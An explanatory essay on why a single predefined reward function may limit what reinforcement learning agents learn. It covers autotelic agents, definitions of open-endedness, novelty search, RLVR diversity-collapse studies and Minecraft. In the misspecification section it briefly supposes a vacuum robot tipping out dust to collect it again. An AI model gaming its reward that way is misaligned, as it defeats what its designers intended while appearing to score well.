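# Open-ended skill discovery: why a single predefined reward function limits what an agent learns

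## What are rewards, goals and skills, and what is the argument about?

Open-ended skill discovery is the problem of building an artificial intelligence agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, that keeps learning to do new things without a person specifying each one. Most work on the problem starts from reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error from a numerical score. Colas, Karch and colleagues (2022) argued in *Language and Culture Internalisation for Human-Like Autotelic AI* that this starting point is too narrow. Standard reinforcement learning uses one score that someone fixed in advance, whereas people master many tasks and make up most of them. Much of the argument depends on what rewards, goals and skills are, so the definitions come first.

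### States, actions and returns

A reinforcement learning problem runs in steps. At each step the environment is in some state, the agent picks an action, the environment moves to a new state, and the agent receives a number, the reward. The rule by which the agent picks its actions is its policy, these days usually a neural network. The rule that produces the numbers is the reward function. (In the more general picture of *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, the agent sees only an observation of the world and has to keep its own internal record of what is going on.)

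For a robot vacuum cleaner, the state is the robot's position, its battery charge and the location of the dust. The actions are to roll forward, turn or head for the dock. An engineer might write a reward function that gives 1 point for each gram of dust collected and −10 points if the battery runs flat in the middle of the room.

The cleaner should not simply grab the nearest dust, because what it does now affects what it can collect later. Training therefore aims at the return, the sum of all rewards from now on, with later ones counting for less:

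$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k}$$

Here $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number above 0 and no greater than 1. Suppose the cleaner can either pick up 1 gram at once and then find nothing more, or cross the room and collect 3 grams on the fifth step. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the trip is worth $0.9^4 \times 3 \approx 1.97$ and the nearby gram is worth 1, so crossing the room is better. With $\gamma = 0.5$, the trip is worth only about 0.19, so picking up the nearby gram is better. Most environments involve chance, so the agent aims to maximise the expected return, which is an average over everything that might happen under the policy. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) still gives this as the objective.

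Researchers combine these pieces into a Markov decision process, $\mathcal{M} = \{\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{T}, \rho_0, R\}$, which consists of the states, the actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, the distribution of starting states, and the reward function. The first four describe the agent and its world, and only $R$ determines what counts as doing well. Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020) note in *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* that in a traditional problem, the agent has no access to $R$ and receives only the reward values for the transitions it goes through. The vacuum cleaner, for example, receives its points but doesn't have access to the rule about grams of dust.

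### From one reward to self-set goals

In everyday speech the vacuum cleaner has a goal, a clean floor. Nothing inside the cleaner represents that goal, though, and a psychologist would hesitate to use the word. The survey by Colas and colleagues borrows a definition from psychology, on which a goal is a mental representation of some future thing that an organism is committed to approach or avoid, and turns it into a formal pair:

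$$g = (z_g, R_g)$$

The first element, $z_g$, is a compact description of what to achieve. The second, $R_g$, is a goal-achievement function that measures progress towards it. For a robot arm, $z_g$ might be a block's target coordinates, and $R_g$ might return 1 whenever the block is within a small distance of them and 0 otherwise. The description can also be a sentence, such as "grow any blue object", in which case $R_g$ is a classifier that determines whether the current state fits the sentence.

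A skill is a goal together with a policy that reaches it. An agent can use one network for many skills by learning a goal-conditioned policy, which takes the goal's description $z_g$ as an extra input and chooses actions based on both the state and the goal. A set of goals and a goal-conditioned policy trained to reach them form a repertoire of skills.

Two changes to the Markov decision process lead from ordinary reinforcement learning to self-set goals. First, multi-goal reinforcement learning replaces the single $R$ with a family of reward functions, one for each goal. The vacuum cleaner might now accept "clean the kitchen", "wait by the door" or "push the chair to the wall", but the engineer still writes the list of goals and the reward function for each. The second change removes the rewards altogether, which leaves $\{\mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}, \mathcal{T}, \rho_0\}$ and no task. The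 agent then has to come up with any goals it pursues and check its own progress. An agent that does so is called autotelic, from the Greek for "self" and "end".

The label "autotelic" covers a wide range of agents. A fully autotelic agent would learn how to describe goals, which goals are possible, which to try next, and how to tell when it has reached one. Yet Colas and colleagues call any agent autotelic if it selects its own goals, even if people supplied everything else. Their example is Agent57, a program for playing Atari video games. At the start of each episode, it picks a setting that determines how much weight to give its own exploration bonus relative to the game's score. Its designers did not describe this in terms of goals, but Agent57 qualifies if the setting is treated as a goal and the mechanism that picks it is counted as part of the agent. Whether an agent "sets its own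 goals" therefore depends partly on where one draws the agent's boundary, and it always makes sense to ask which parts the engineers wrote.

An agent without an outside reward also needs some reason to pursue one goal over another, or to do anything at all. Psychologists call the human counterpart intrinsic motivation. *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a student who does mathematics homework because it is interesting, and is therefore intrinsically motivated, while a classmate who does it for the grade is extrinsically motivated. For a machine, the equivalent is a learning signal that the agent computes from its own experience, independent of any outside task. These signals come in two kinds.

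Knowledge-based motivation rewards an agent for novelty or surprise, judged by comparing what happens with what the agent predicted. A robot arm that tugs at a drawer for the first time earns a lot of reward when the drawer slides, and less each time after that as its predictions improve. A robot with competence-based motivation is rewarded for control. It sets itself the goal of having the drawer open by twenty centimetres, and earns reward for getting it there. Both robots will spend time on the drawer, but only the second ends up with a skill in the sense defined above, because knowledge-based motivation involves no goals. No one can later ask the first robot to open the drawer halfway. This is why researchers have mostly used knowledge-based signals as a bonus on top of an ordinary task reward, to keep an agent exploring when that reward is rare, and competence-based signals to build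 repertoires of skills.

### The argument

The 2022 paper, from a group centred on the French research institute Inria in Bordeaux, is a perspective piece and reports no experiment of its own. It takes chess as its example. For a reinforcement learning agent, learning chess means learning to maximise a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and programs have beaten world champions at the game. But the human champions, Colas and colleagues observe, can also run, cook, draw a cat or make a friend laugh. Set out in steps, the argument goes like this:

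1. People become good at a great many different things, and they think up most of these tasks themselves.
2. Reinforcement learning in its standard form trains an agent on a single predefined reward function, and the agent acquires only the competence which that function measures.
3. A skill is a goal plus a policy that reaches it, so open-ended skill discovery presupposes an ability to invent and select one's own goals and reward functions.
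4. Therefore, an agent that is to build an open-ended repertoire of skills, as people do, needs an extended form of reinforcement learning in which it generates its own goals and rewards.

The claim about people is empirical and could be false, because psychologists might find that children take most of their tasks from parents, schools and one another. The claim about standard training is also empirical, except for its opening clause, which describes the formalism. The definition of a reward function allows an agent to learn many different abilities while maximising it. The chess example shows only that one narrow reward gives a narrow result. To support the general claim, someone would have to show that richer rewards in richer worlds also give narrow results.

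The remaining link, between skills and self-set goals, is conceptual, and the definition of a skill supports only part of it. If every skill contains a goal, then new skills need new goals, but the agent does not have to invent them. A teacher could supply them one after another, or a program could generate them. *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents* (Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues, 2023) allows for this by defining "extrinsic" open-ended agents, whose goals come from outside, and "teachable" ones, whose goal-setting other agents can influence. The paper also gives the best reason for wanting agents to invent their own goals, which is that designers cannot write reward functions in advance for tasks they cannot anticipate. This is a good reason not to rely on a fixed list of goals, but a weaker reason for leaving out teachers and task generators, which can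 respond as the agent learns.

Colas and colleagues move partly in this direction in their 2022 paper, conceding that existing autotelic agents fall well short of human open-endedness. These agents generate concrete goals, mostly to make the visual input match some target, and the goals tend to resemble effects the agent has already experienced. Drawing on the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, Colas and colleagues propose immersing agents in human language and culture, so that they learn from other people how to imagine goals beyond their own past.

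The argument is about who decides the content of the reward, and when, rather than whether agents should have rewards at all. The main objection is therefore to the reward function being predefined, more than to there being only one. An agent that sets its own goals is still a reinforcement learner. *Agent-centric learning*, a 2025 paper that is critical of intrinsic motivation, points out that such agents still maximise a scalar reward, though a different or composite one. Competence-based methods even tend to assume that a reward function can define every goal, as *Towards a Formal Theory of the Need for Competence* (2025) observes.

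### What "open-ended" means

The conclusion also depends on what "open-ended" means, and researchers used the word for years without agreeing on a definition. Sigaud and colleagues offer a deliberately minimal one for any process that produces things over time, whether goals, behaviours or organisms. An observer considers the process open-ended if, after any point in time, it will eventually produce something new to that observer. Such a process must therefore produce infinitely many distinct things.

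The observer, who may be a person or an algorithm that measures novelty, alone decides what counts as new. If the observer is undemanding, trivial cases qualify as open-ended, such as an agent whose goals are to count to 1, then to 2, then to 3, or a vehicle that aims at ever higher speeds, approaching its maximum without reaching it. Sigaud and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest either a stricter observer or a requirement that the process keep producing new kinds of goal as well as new goals. They also note that an agent that sets its own goals is not necessarily open-ended, because it may draw on the same limited set for ever. Their definition also does not require the agent to get better at reaching its goals.

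Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, fill in what "new" means. Their observer watches a sequence of artifacts and keeps a statistical model that predicts the ones to come. Write $\ell(t,T)$ for the observer's error in predicting artifact $T$ after seeing the first $t$. The system is novel if a harder artifact always lies further ahead:

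$$\forall t,\ \forall T>t,\ \exists T'>T:\ \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

It is learnable if seeing more of the history always makes a given artifact easier to predict:

$$\forall T,\ \forall t<t'<T:\ \mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

An open-ended system has to be both novel and learnable to an observer. Counting upwards isn't novel, because an observer who has spotted the rule can predict every later number. A television showing random static also stops being novel once the observer has learned the statistics of the noise. If someone keeps switching the television to arbitrary new channels, each switch may be surprising, but the sequence isn't learnable because past channels don't help the observer predict the next one.

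This is more exact, but much still depends on the observer. Hughes and colleagues imagine a system that designs aircraft. A mouse finds the designs novel but can't learn from them, an engineering student finds them both novel and learnable, and an alien who already knows all about flight finds nothing novel in them. The observer also decides which features of an artifact matter by choosing the error measure, but must choose it before knowing anything about the system. Memory matters too, because a reader who works through increasingly hard encyclopedia articles and forgets what a derivative is will find the chain rule harder to follow. The judgment also depends on how long the observer watches. AdA, an agent that learned to solve tasks drawn from 25 billion variants in a simulated 3D world, stays open-ended for about a month of training before its novelty levels off.

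Hughes and colleagues' first example of an open-ended system is AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at the board game Go. During training it kept producing strategies that surprised experts, and experts who studied its play got better at playing against it. AlphaGo also learned from a simple predefined reward, winning at Go. So by this definition, a system trained on one fixed reward can be open-ended. AlphaGo lacks the breadth that the chess champion's cooking and drawing illustrate, but neither definition requires it.

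## Why does training on one fixed reward narrow what an agent learns?

AlphaGo's reward depended only on Go, so it is unsurprising that it learned nothing else. The claim that fixed rewards narrow agents in general needs more support, which comes from mathematical results about the best policy under a given reward and from experiments on what happens to agents as they train toward that policy.

### Policies as points

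Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning*, describe a policy by where it spends its time. The state occupancy of a policy $\pi$ is the discounted share of time that it spends in each state $s$:

$$\rho^\pi(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t P_t^\pi(s)$$

Here $P_t^\pi(s)$ is the probability that the policy is in state $s$ at step $t$, and the factor $1-\gamma$ makes the shares add up to 1. In a world with three states, each policy has three shares, which are the coordinates of a point.

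An agent can't reach every point. A vacuum cleaner that starts in a random room can't spend all its time in the kitchen. The points that an agent can reach form a polytope, a shape with flat faces and sharp corners, like a cut gem. The shape has no dents because an agent can always mix two policies, for example by tossing a weighted coin at the start of each episode to choose which one to follow. The mixture's occupancy lies on the straight line between the occupancies of the two policies. A single policy can also produce this occupancy by choosing between the two policies' actions with the right probabilities in each state. Each corner is the occupancy of at least one deterministic policy, which always takes the same action in a given state.

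If the reward depends only on the state, the expected return, scaled by $1-\gamma$, is a dot product:

$$(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r(s_t)\Big] = \sum_s \rho^\pi(s)\,r(s)$$

A reward function defines a direction, and the best policy is the reachable point furthest in that direction. If the reachable points form a shape with flat faces, at least one corner is always among the furthest points. Every corner is also optimal for some reward.

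Suppose that the vacuum cleaner's three states are the kitchen, the hall and the bedroom, and that the polytope has three corners:

| Policy | Occupancy (kitchen, hall, bedroom) | Score under (1, 0, 0) | Score under (1, 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in the kitchen | (0.8, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Stay in the hall | (0.1, 0.8, 0.1) | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Stay in the bedroom | (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) | 0.1 | 0.2 |

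Training on the reward (1, 0, 0), which gives one point for every step in the kitchen, selects the kitchen policy. The other two policies get the same score, so training can't distinguish them. If the owner later wants the cleaner in the bedroom, the kitchen policy scores 0.1 under the new reward, although 0.8 was possible.

An engineer who values both the kitchen and the hall sets the reward to (1, 1, 0). A cleaner that has only learned to stay in the kitchen already gets the optimal score, 0.9. A cleaner that splits its time evenly between the kitchen and hall policies also gets 0.9, so it gains nothing from learning both. If the hall's reward is even slightly lower than the kitchen's, the hall policy is no longer optimal. No reward on these three states can make mixing the two policies strictly better than following the better one alone, because a mixture's score is the average of its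 parts' scores, and an average can't exceed the larger of them.

There is a way round this, which is to enlarge the state. Eysenbach and colleagues do so for rewards that depend on actions, by adding the previous action to the state. In the same way, if the state included a record of the rooms visited in the past hour, the engineer could reward the cleaner for alternating. But the engineer would have to think of alternating first, and the result would still be one corner, this time of a larger polytope. With $|\mathcal{A}|$ actions and $|\mathcal{S}|$ states there can be as many as $|\mathcal{A}|^{|\mathcal{S}|}$ corners, and a single reward usually selects one. (Methods that learn skills without a reward also land on corners, though they too generally miss many of them.)

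The analysis assumes a finite set of states and perfect optimisation, and Eysenbach and colleagues note that a real neural network may be unable to represent some occupancies, which would leave holes in the polytope. More importantly, a corner is a single policy, which can still be very versatile. If the state includes the owner's latest request, a single corner might be a cleaner that carries out a thousand different requests. The geometry does show that an agent has no incentive to learn anything that leaves its score unchanged. How much it must learn to score highly depends on the world and the task.

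### Deception

Training on a fixed reward often fails to find the best policy because the reward leads the learner into a dead end. Researchers in evolutionary computation call this deception. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) compares it to a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when the wearer pulls their fingers apart. The wearer escapes by first pushing the fingers together, so a reward for pulling them apart would penalise the one move that works. The paper calls such intermediate moves stepping stones and argues that the more ambitious a goal is, the harder it is to write a reward function that gives credit for them.

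Their main experiment put a simulated robot in a maze. The robot had six sensors for the distance to the nearest wall and four for the direction of the goal. They trained its controller with an evolutionary program called NEAT, which keeps a population of small neural networks (250 in this case), scores each one, and breeds new networks from the high scorers, adding neurons and connections over time. The score serves as the reward. In the ordinary version, it was a constant minus the robot's distance from the goal at the end of its run. The mazes had blind alleys that ended near the goal, and in the harder maze the robots had to pass through regions with much lower scores to reach the goal.

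The alternative, novelty search, used the same program with a different score. Lehman and Stanley described each robot's behaviour by the place where it ended up, and rewarded it for ending up far from where others had:

$$\text{novelty}(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\text{dist}(x,\mu_i)$$

The $\mu_i$ are the $k$ most similar behaviours in the current population and an archive of earlier behaviours that were novel when they appeared. The score did not depend on the distance to the goal. The experimenters checked whether a robot had reached the goal only to know when to stop.

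On the easier map, both methods succeeded in all 40 runs, but novelty search needed about 18,000 evaluations on average and the distance score about 56,000. On the harder map, novelty search succeeded in 39 of 40 runs and the distance score in 3. Lehman and Stanley also tried giving the robots random scores on this map, which succeeded in 4 of 40 runs, so rewarding progress towards the goal worked no better there than scoring at random. Under the distance score, the robots' final positions clustered around the dead ends, while under novelty search they spread through the whole maze. In the most deceptive maze in *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017), searching for the objective found no solution in 100 runs.

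People designed these mazes to be deceptive, so the counts are weak evidence of how common the problem is. Lehman and Stanley's second experiment is better evidence because nobody designed walking to be deceptive. They trained a simulated two-legged robot and rewarded it either for distance travelled or for novelty, with 50 runs of each. Robots rewarded for novelty walked 4.04 metres on average in 15 simulated seconds, compared with 2.88 metres for those rewarded for distance. More than 40% of the runs with the distance reward converged on gaits of fewer than four steps.

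Novelty search also did poorly when Lehman and Stanley removed two outer walls from the hard maze. It succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs, and search rewarded by the distance score succeeded in 2. A robot could now earn novelty by wandering into a slightly different part of the empty space outside, without learning anything about the maze. Novelty search doesn't use the goal as a reward, but it still depends on the experimenters making a sensible choice about which differences in behaviour count. When Lehman and Stanley described behaviour by the distance score, so that all robots equally far from the goal counted as the same, novelty search solved the enclosed hard maze in only 11 of 40 runs.

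All of this concerns evolution, which scores whole runs and breeds from the highest scorers, whereas reinforcement learning usually adjusts one policy step by step. Deception is a risk for both because both build on whatever scores well now. Enough exploration could in principle overcome deception, because it is a problem of search, but the point about corners applies even to an agent that has found the optimum.

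### Language models with checked answers

The largest body of recent evidence comes from language models. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a base model, which has already learned from a huge amount of text, writes solutions to math or programming problems. A program checks each final answer and gives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Two different correct solutions earn the same reward, as the kitchen and the hall do under (1, 1, 0).

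Researchers measure the effect with pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem succeeds. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

This measures reliability when the model gets one attempt, but something closer to breadth when it gets hundreds, because a problem that the model solves in 1% of tries has a 92% chance of being solved at least once in 256 tries.

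Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used this measure to compare trained models with their base models. They tested Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion on six mathematics benchmarks, from school problems (GSM8K) to the AIME, a hard American competition. They also tested models on programming and problems with images. The trained models scored higher with one attempt, but the base models caught up and overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was ahead by about 9 percentage points at 128 attempts.

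In a separate experiment, Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves and followed it over time. They used GRPO, a common algorithm that samples several answers to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The figures are the percentages of problems solved on two test sets:

| Training steps | Omni-MATH, 1 attempt | Omni-MATH, 256 attempts | MATH500, 1 attempt | MATH500, 256 attempts |
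|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2 | 69.1 | 34.5 | 96.2 |
| 150 | 25.1 | 68.3 | 74.4 | 97.2 |
| 300 | 27.1 | 66.6 | 75.4 | 96.0 |
| 450 | 28.3 | 63.9 | 76.3 | 95.4 |

Reliability rose throughout training, but breadth ended lower than it began. Breadth did not decline immediately on every benchmark. After 150 steps, the trained model was slightly ahead of the original model on MATH500, even with 256 attempts.

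The base models could solve nearly every problem that the trained models could. Of the 30 problems on the 2024 AIME, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once. The trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. In a sample of programming problems, the trained model solved only one that the base model did not. The base models might have reached some correct answers by lucky guesses, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. On GSM8K, the base model had produced at least one sound solution for 24 of the 25 such problems it solved. They concluded that this kind of training makes a model better at finding solutions it could already reach but doesn't add new ones. By contrast, a model trained on worked solutions from a stronger model solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts.

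*UpSkill* (Shah, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example of why training on one fixed reward might narrow what a model learns. Suppose a model assigns 70% probability to the answer "yes" and 30% to "no". To maximise its chance of being right on a single attempt, it should say "yes" every time. But then further attempts can't help, so if the answer is "no", the model will never find it.

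One reply was that the training runs were too short. ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning, 2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for much longer, and its developers argued that with enough training a model can find solutions that its base model can't. Others questioned pass@k itself. Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real*, then examined whether the disputed crossovers were statistically sound. A crossover counted only if the trained model was significantly ahead at some number of attempts and significantly behind at a larger number.

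Most published crossovers failed this test. Under the usual limits on answer length, only one of nine public models passed, by a narrow margin, and none passed after a correction for testing so many models. The nine included four of the models that Yue and colleagues had relied on. The length limit mattered a great deal because base models produce long, rambling answers, and an answer that reaches the limit counts as wrong. With a limit of 8,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), 31% of one base model's answers reached the limit, compared with 12% for the model trained from it.

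Yang therefore ran a cleaner comparison on 1,060 new competition problems, with a limit of about 32,000 tokens and 128 attempts per problem. ProRL's model was 11.4 points ahead of its base model with one attempt but 2.1 points behind with 128. A second 1.5-billion-parameter model showed the same reversal, while two 7-billion-parameter models showed no significant loss. So prolonged training did not remove the effect in ProRL's model, though the effect is small and far from universal.

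The effect of training is also very uneven across problems. Yang found two AIME problems that ProRL's base model solved in 14 of 128 attempts each. After training, the model solved one in 105 attempts and the other in none. On average, training made hard problems easier. The loss came from the 2–3% of problems that the base model could sometimes solve but for which the trained model settled on one wrong answer, often the base model's most common mistake. This looks a lot like Shah and colleagues' 70/30 example.

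*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports gains that the totals don't show. Some problems that the base model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training, while a larger number of others dropped out of reach. The paper attributes the losses to training that continues after it has stopped being useful. A typical training run makes eight attempts at each problem. If even one succeeds, the estimated chance of success in 256 attempts is already almost 100%, so further practice on that problem can hardly raise that chance but can still make the model's attempts less varied. Between the fifth and twentieth passes through the training data, the average score on two benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7% with one attempt per problem, but fell from 75.2% to 70.6% with 256.

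Chen and colleagues therefore tried training only on problems where all eight attempts had failed. Since there is no success to reinforce, training on such a problem can only make the sampled wrong answers less likely. This still raised success within 256 attempts above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. Their new method also includes problems with a few successes, but a problem with none counts nearly three times as much as one with a single success, and problems with four or more don't count at all. It also reinforces correct answers less strongly than usual. On the 30 problems of the 2025 AIME, the base model solved 53.3% within 256 attempts. Ordinary GRPO lowered this to 46.7%, while the new method raised it to 63.3%, which is only three more problems than the base model solved. On three easier benchmarks, the new method roughly matched the base model at 256 attempts, but on two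 of them its single-attempt accuracy was lower than GRPO's. All these methods based the reward on whether the answer was right and differed in how training used the results, so it is hard to maintain that a right-or-wrong reward limits a model to what its base model could do.

Sharpening old abilities is hard to distinguish from gaining new ones. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) points out that the chance of completing a long chain of reasoning shrinks exponentially with its length. Suppose a solution takes 50 steps and the model gets each step right 80% of the time. It will complete the chain about once in 70,000 attempts. If training raises the figure to 95% per step, it will succeed about once in 13 attempts. The model can then solve a problem it almost never solved before, without having learned any new kind of step.

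Later work has mostly refined this account of a trade-off. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) treats a model as dividing its effort among strategies shared across problems. It proves that when different strategies suit different problems, any update that raises average single-attempt success must lower success on some problem. If the losses reach the hardest problems, the base model will eventually overtake the trained one as the number of attempts grows. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports the same pattern in a newer model, Qwen3-14B, which gained 2.1 points with one attempt but fell from 66.7% to 63.3% with 64. On a test as short as the AIME, that drop would be a single problem, so by Yang's standard it proves little on its own. Yang's own controlled experiment gives stronger evidence. He trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with four variants of GRPO and gave each trained version up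 to 4,096 attempts at 3,000 new problems. All four fell behind the base model at around 200 attempts and stayed behind.

My reading of the dispute is limited because all of these experiments used open models with at most 32 billion parameters, and nearly all of the problems were mathematical.

 

The effect of a fixed reward also depends on where training starts. A base language model has already learned a great variety of human solutions, and training it on a fixed reward tends to trade some of that variety for reliability. Yue and colleagues contrast base models with game-playing programs like AlphaGo Zero, which start from nothing and keep improving with no obvious ceiling. An agent that starts from scratch has no such variety to lose, but by the geometric argument above, it may never learn skills the reward doesn't require.

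### When the reward is exactly right

This narrowing is a separate problem from misspecification, where the reward differs from what the designer wanted. For example, if the vacuum cleaner gets a point for each gram of dust it collects, it might learn to tip the dust out and collect it again. The remedy for misspecification is a better reward for the same task.

An agent can learn too narrowly even when the reward matches what the designer wants. A designer who wants the cleaner in the kitchen and writes (1, 0, 0) gets a machine that works there but is no use in the bedroom. In the maze, distance from the goal is only a stand-in for reaching it, but the exact reward, 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, gives no guidance until some robot gets there. Until then every robot scores 0, so the choice of which to breed from is in effect random. Random scores solved the hard maze in 4 of 40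 runs.

The language models are a less clear case. Their checkers reward something slightly different from good reasoning, since a wrong argument can reach a right answer, and Chen and colleagues suspect that part of the early improvement is only models learning to present answers in the expected form. Still, the designers wanted correct answers, and the models give more of them. If the designers also wanted variety, then the reward was misspecified, but they can fix that when they know what they left out. Shah and colleagues, for example, added a reward for producing distinguishable solutions, which raised success over several attempts by about 3% in two models, though a third model got worse.

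Nobody can write a reward in advance that covers everything anyone will ever want from an agent because, as Sigaud and colleagues pointed out, designers can't anticipate every task. Taken to its limit, the objection implies that all narrowness is misspecification, since a perfect reward would cover all those tasks. The case against a predefined reward rests on the tasks that designers can't foresee, since more careful reward design helps with the rest.

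## Could one reward function be enough after all?

Designers would not need to foresee every task if the agent's surroundings forced it to learn a wide range of abilities. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) turns this idea into a general hypothesis that intelligence and the abilities that go with it "can be understood as subserving the maximisation of reward".

"Reward is enough" gives the example of a squirrel that acts to keep its hunger down. To do that well, it has to tell good nuts from bad ones, handle them, plan where to hide them, remember the hiding places and mislead other squirrels about them. The squirrel doesn't need separate rewards for remembering or misleading, because it would go hungry if it couldn't do them. A bolder example is an agent that gets a reward of +1 for each round pebble it collects. To collect as many as possible, it might have to understand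 tides, use vehicles, persuade people to help, quarry new pebbles and eventually build a corporation.

Set out in steps, the argument is:

1. In a world as complex as ours, an agent can't score highly on most rewards without a wide range of abilities.
2. So an agent that does score highly has those abilities.
3. A good enough learner in such a world will come to score highly by trial and error.

The geometry of rewards is consistent with the first step, since the best policy for a single reward can be very versatile. Silver and colleagues claim that language, perception and other abilities would arise from many quite ordinary rewards that are not defined in terms of those abilities. This is stronger than claiming that a designer can find a reward for any given behaviour, for example by rewarding an agent for each grammatical sentence, which they accept is possible.

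The best evidence in "Reward Is Enough" is AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo. Its reward was 0 until the last move, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss. Earlier researchers had studied Go openings, shapes, tactics and endgames separately, each with its own objective, and struggled to combine them. AlphaZero learned all of them together from this one reward. But these abilities are all within Go, and it is a conjecture that the same approach extends to richer worlds.

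Critics found the hypothesis hard to test. TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) calls it "so vague as to be almost meaningless", and objects that Silver and colleagues mostly point out that known solutions are consistent with it. If an agent turns out narrow, a defender can always reply that its world was too simple or its learning algorithm too weak. Glukhov (2022), in *Reward is not enough*, sees the hypothesis as a return to behaviourism, the school of psychology that explained behaviour through reinforcement. Silver and colleagues had already answered that their agents, unlike the behaviourists' subjects, can build and use internal states.

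The third step is the most doubtful. Silver and colleagues don't guarantee how much experience a learner would need, and they concede that one can construct environments where learning fails. The pebble collector faces the same trap as Lehman and Stanley's maze robots. It can get steady reward by walking along one beach, while building a corporation may require long periods of collecting fewer pebbles. Even a collector that built one would have learned only what helps it collect pebbles, so it might be very persuasive but would have had no reason to learn to draw a cat.

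A forum post, *Reward Is Not Enough*, uses a songbird to illustrate a different difficulty. Suppose the bird's brain rewards it for singing well, and the same reward influences how it divides its time between singing practice and finding food. A poor singer would get little reward from practice and so tend to practise less, just when it needs practice most. A reward that works well for learning a skill can therefore work badly for deciding when to practise it. Silver and colleagues have a possible reply, because they allow an agent's internal reward to differ from the designer's goal as long as it serves that goal.

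### Rewards that depend on the user

Four years later, two of the four, Silver and Sutton (2025), returned to the question of where rewards come from. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* contrasts two ways of rewarding an assistant that suggests cake recipes. An expert can judge the recipe before anyone has baked it, or someone can eat the cake and report whether it was tasty. Silver and Sutton call the second kind of reward "grounded" because it measures the effect of the agent's action. An expert's advance judgment limits the agent to ideas the expert can appreciate, whereas grounded rewards such as exam results, heart rates, profits and carbon dioxide levels do not.

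Silver and Sutton still cite the argument that a single grounded reward might be enough, but they add that pursuing one reward doesn't at first seem to give people a general-purpose AI that they can steer towards whatever they want. They propose a reward function that is itself a neural network, which takes in the agent's interactions with the user and the environment and outputs a single number. That number might depend on heart rate, sleep and steps taken if the user asks to get fitter, or on exam results if the user wants to learn Spanish. Feedback on the user's satisfaction then corrects the network over time.

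An agent rewarded for satisfying its user still maximises one number, but what that number measures depends on the user's request and can change during learning, so the reward is no longer predefined. The higher-level goal of satisfying the user stays fixed. Such an agent is much like the "teachable" agents of Sigaud and colleagues.

Silver and Sutton's history of the field also fits the case against a single predefined reward. They write that reinforcement learning mastered simulated, closed problems that each had one precise reward, but didn't progress to open-ended problems with many ill-defined rewards. Agents gained broad abilities when developers trained them on human data.

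### Minecraft

The video game Minecraft is closer than Go to the rich worlds that Silver and colleagues have in mind. Each game has a new, randomly generated landscape, and players can use more than 350 recipes to make things. Researchers have concentrated on one challenge, getting a diamond, which takes experienced players about 20 minutes. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023) presented DreamerV3, the first program to get a diamond from scratch without human data. DreamerV3 learns a world model, a network that predicts what will happen next, and practises in the situations it predicts. In all ten training runs, it found at least one diamond within 100 million steps.

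People who knew the game wrote the route to the diamond into the single reward behind this long chain of skills. The reward counts 12 milestones: three wooden materials (a log, a plank and a stick), a crafting table and a furnace, cobblestone, iron ore and an iron ingot, pickaxes made of wood, stone and iron, and finally the diamond. The agent gets +1 the first time it obtains each item in an episode, plus or minus 0.01 for each heart of health it regains or loses.

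The milestones, which come from a series of competitions, seem to matter a great deal. *The MineRL 2020 Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning using Human Priors* (2021) states that an agent exploring at random has practically no chance of finding a diamond. Under the rules in *The MineRL 2019 Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning using Human Priors* (2019), an agent earned 1 point for a log, 32 for a furnace and 1,024 for the diamond. In a test in *Auto MC-Reward* (2023), an agent with only a sparse reward failed to learn to search for diamonds until a language model wrote it a reward with more frequent feedback.

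DreamerV3 did learn to do some things it wasn't directly rewarded for. For example, a second log earns no reward, but the agent learns to gather several because it needs them to make the next items. This is the effect that Silver and colleagues describe, over a short part of the chain. Over the whole chain, the effect remained weak even with rewards for the milestones. By the end of training, the agent got a diamond in only 0.4% of episodes, and its average score was 9.1.

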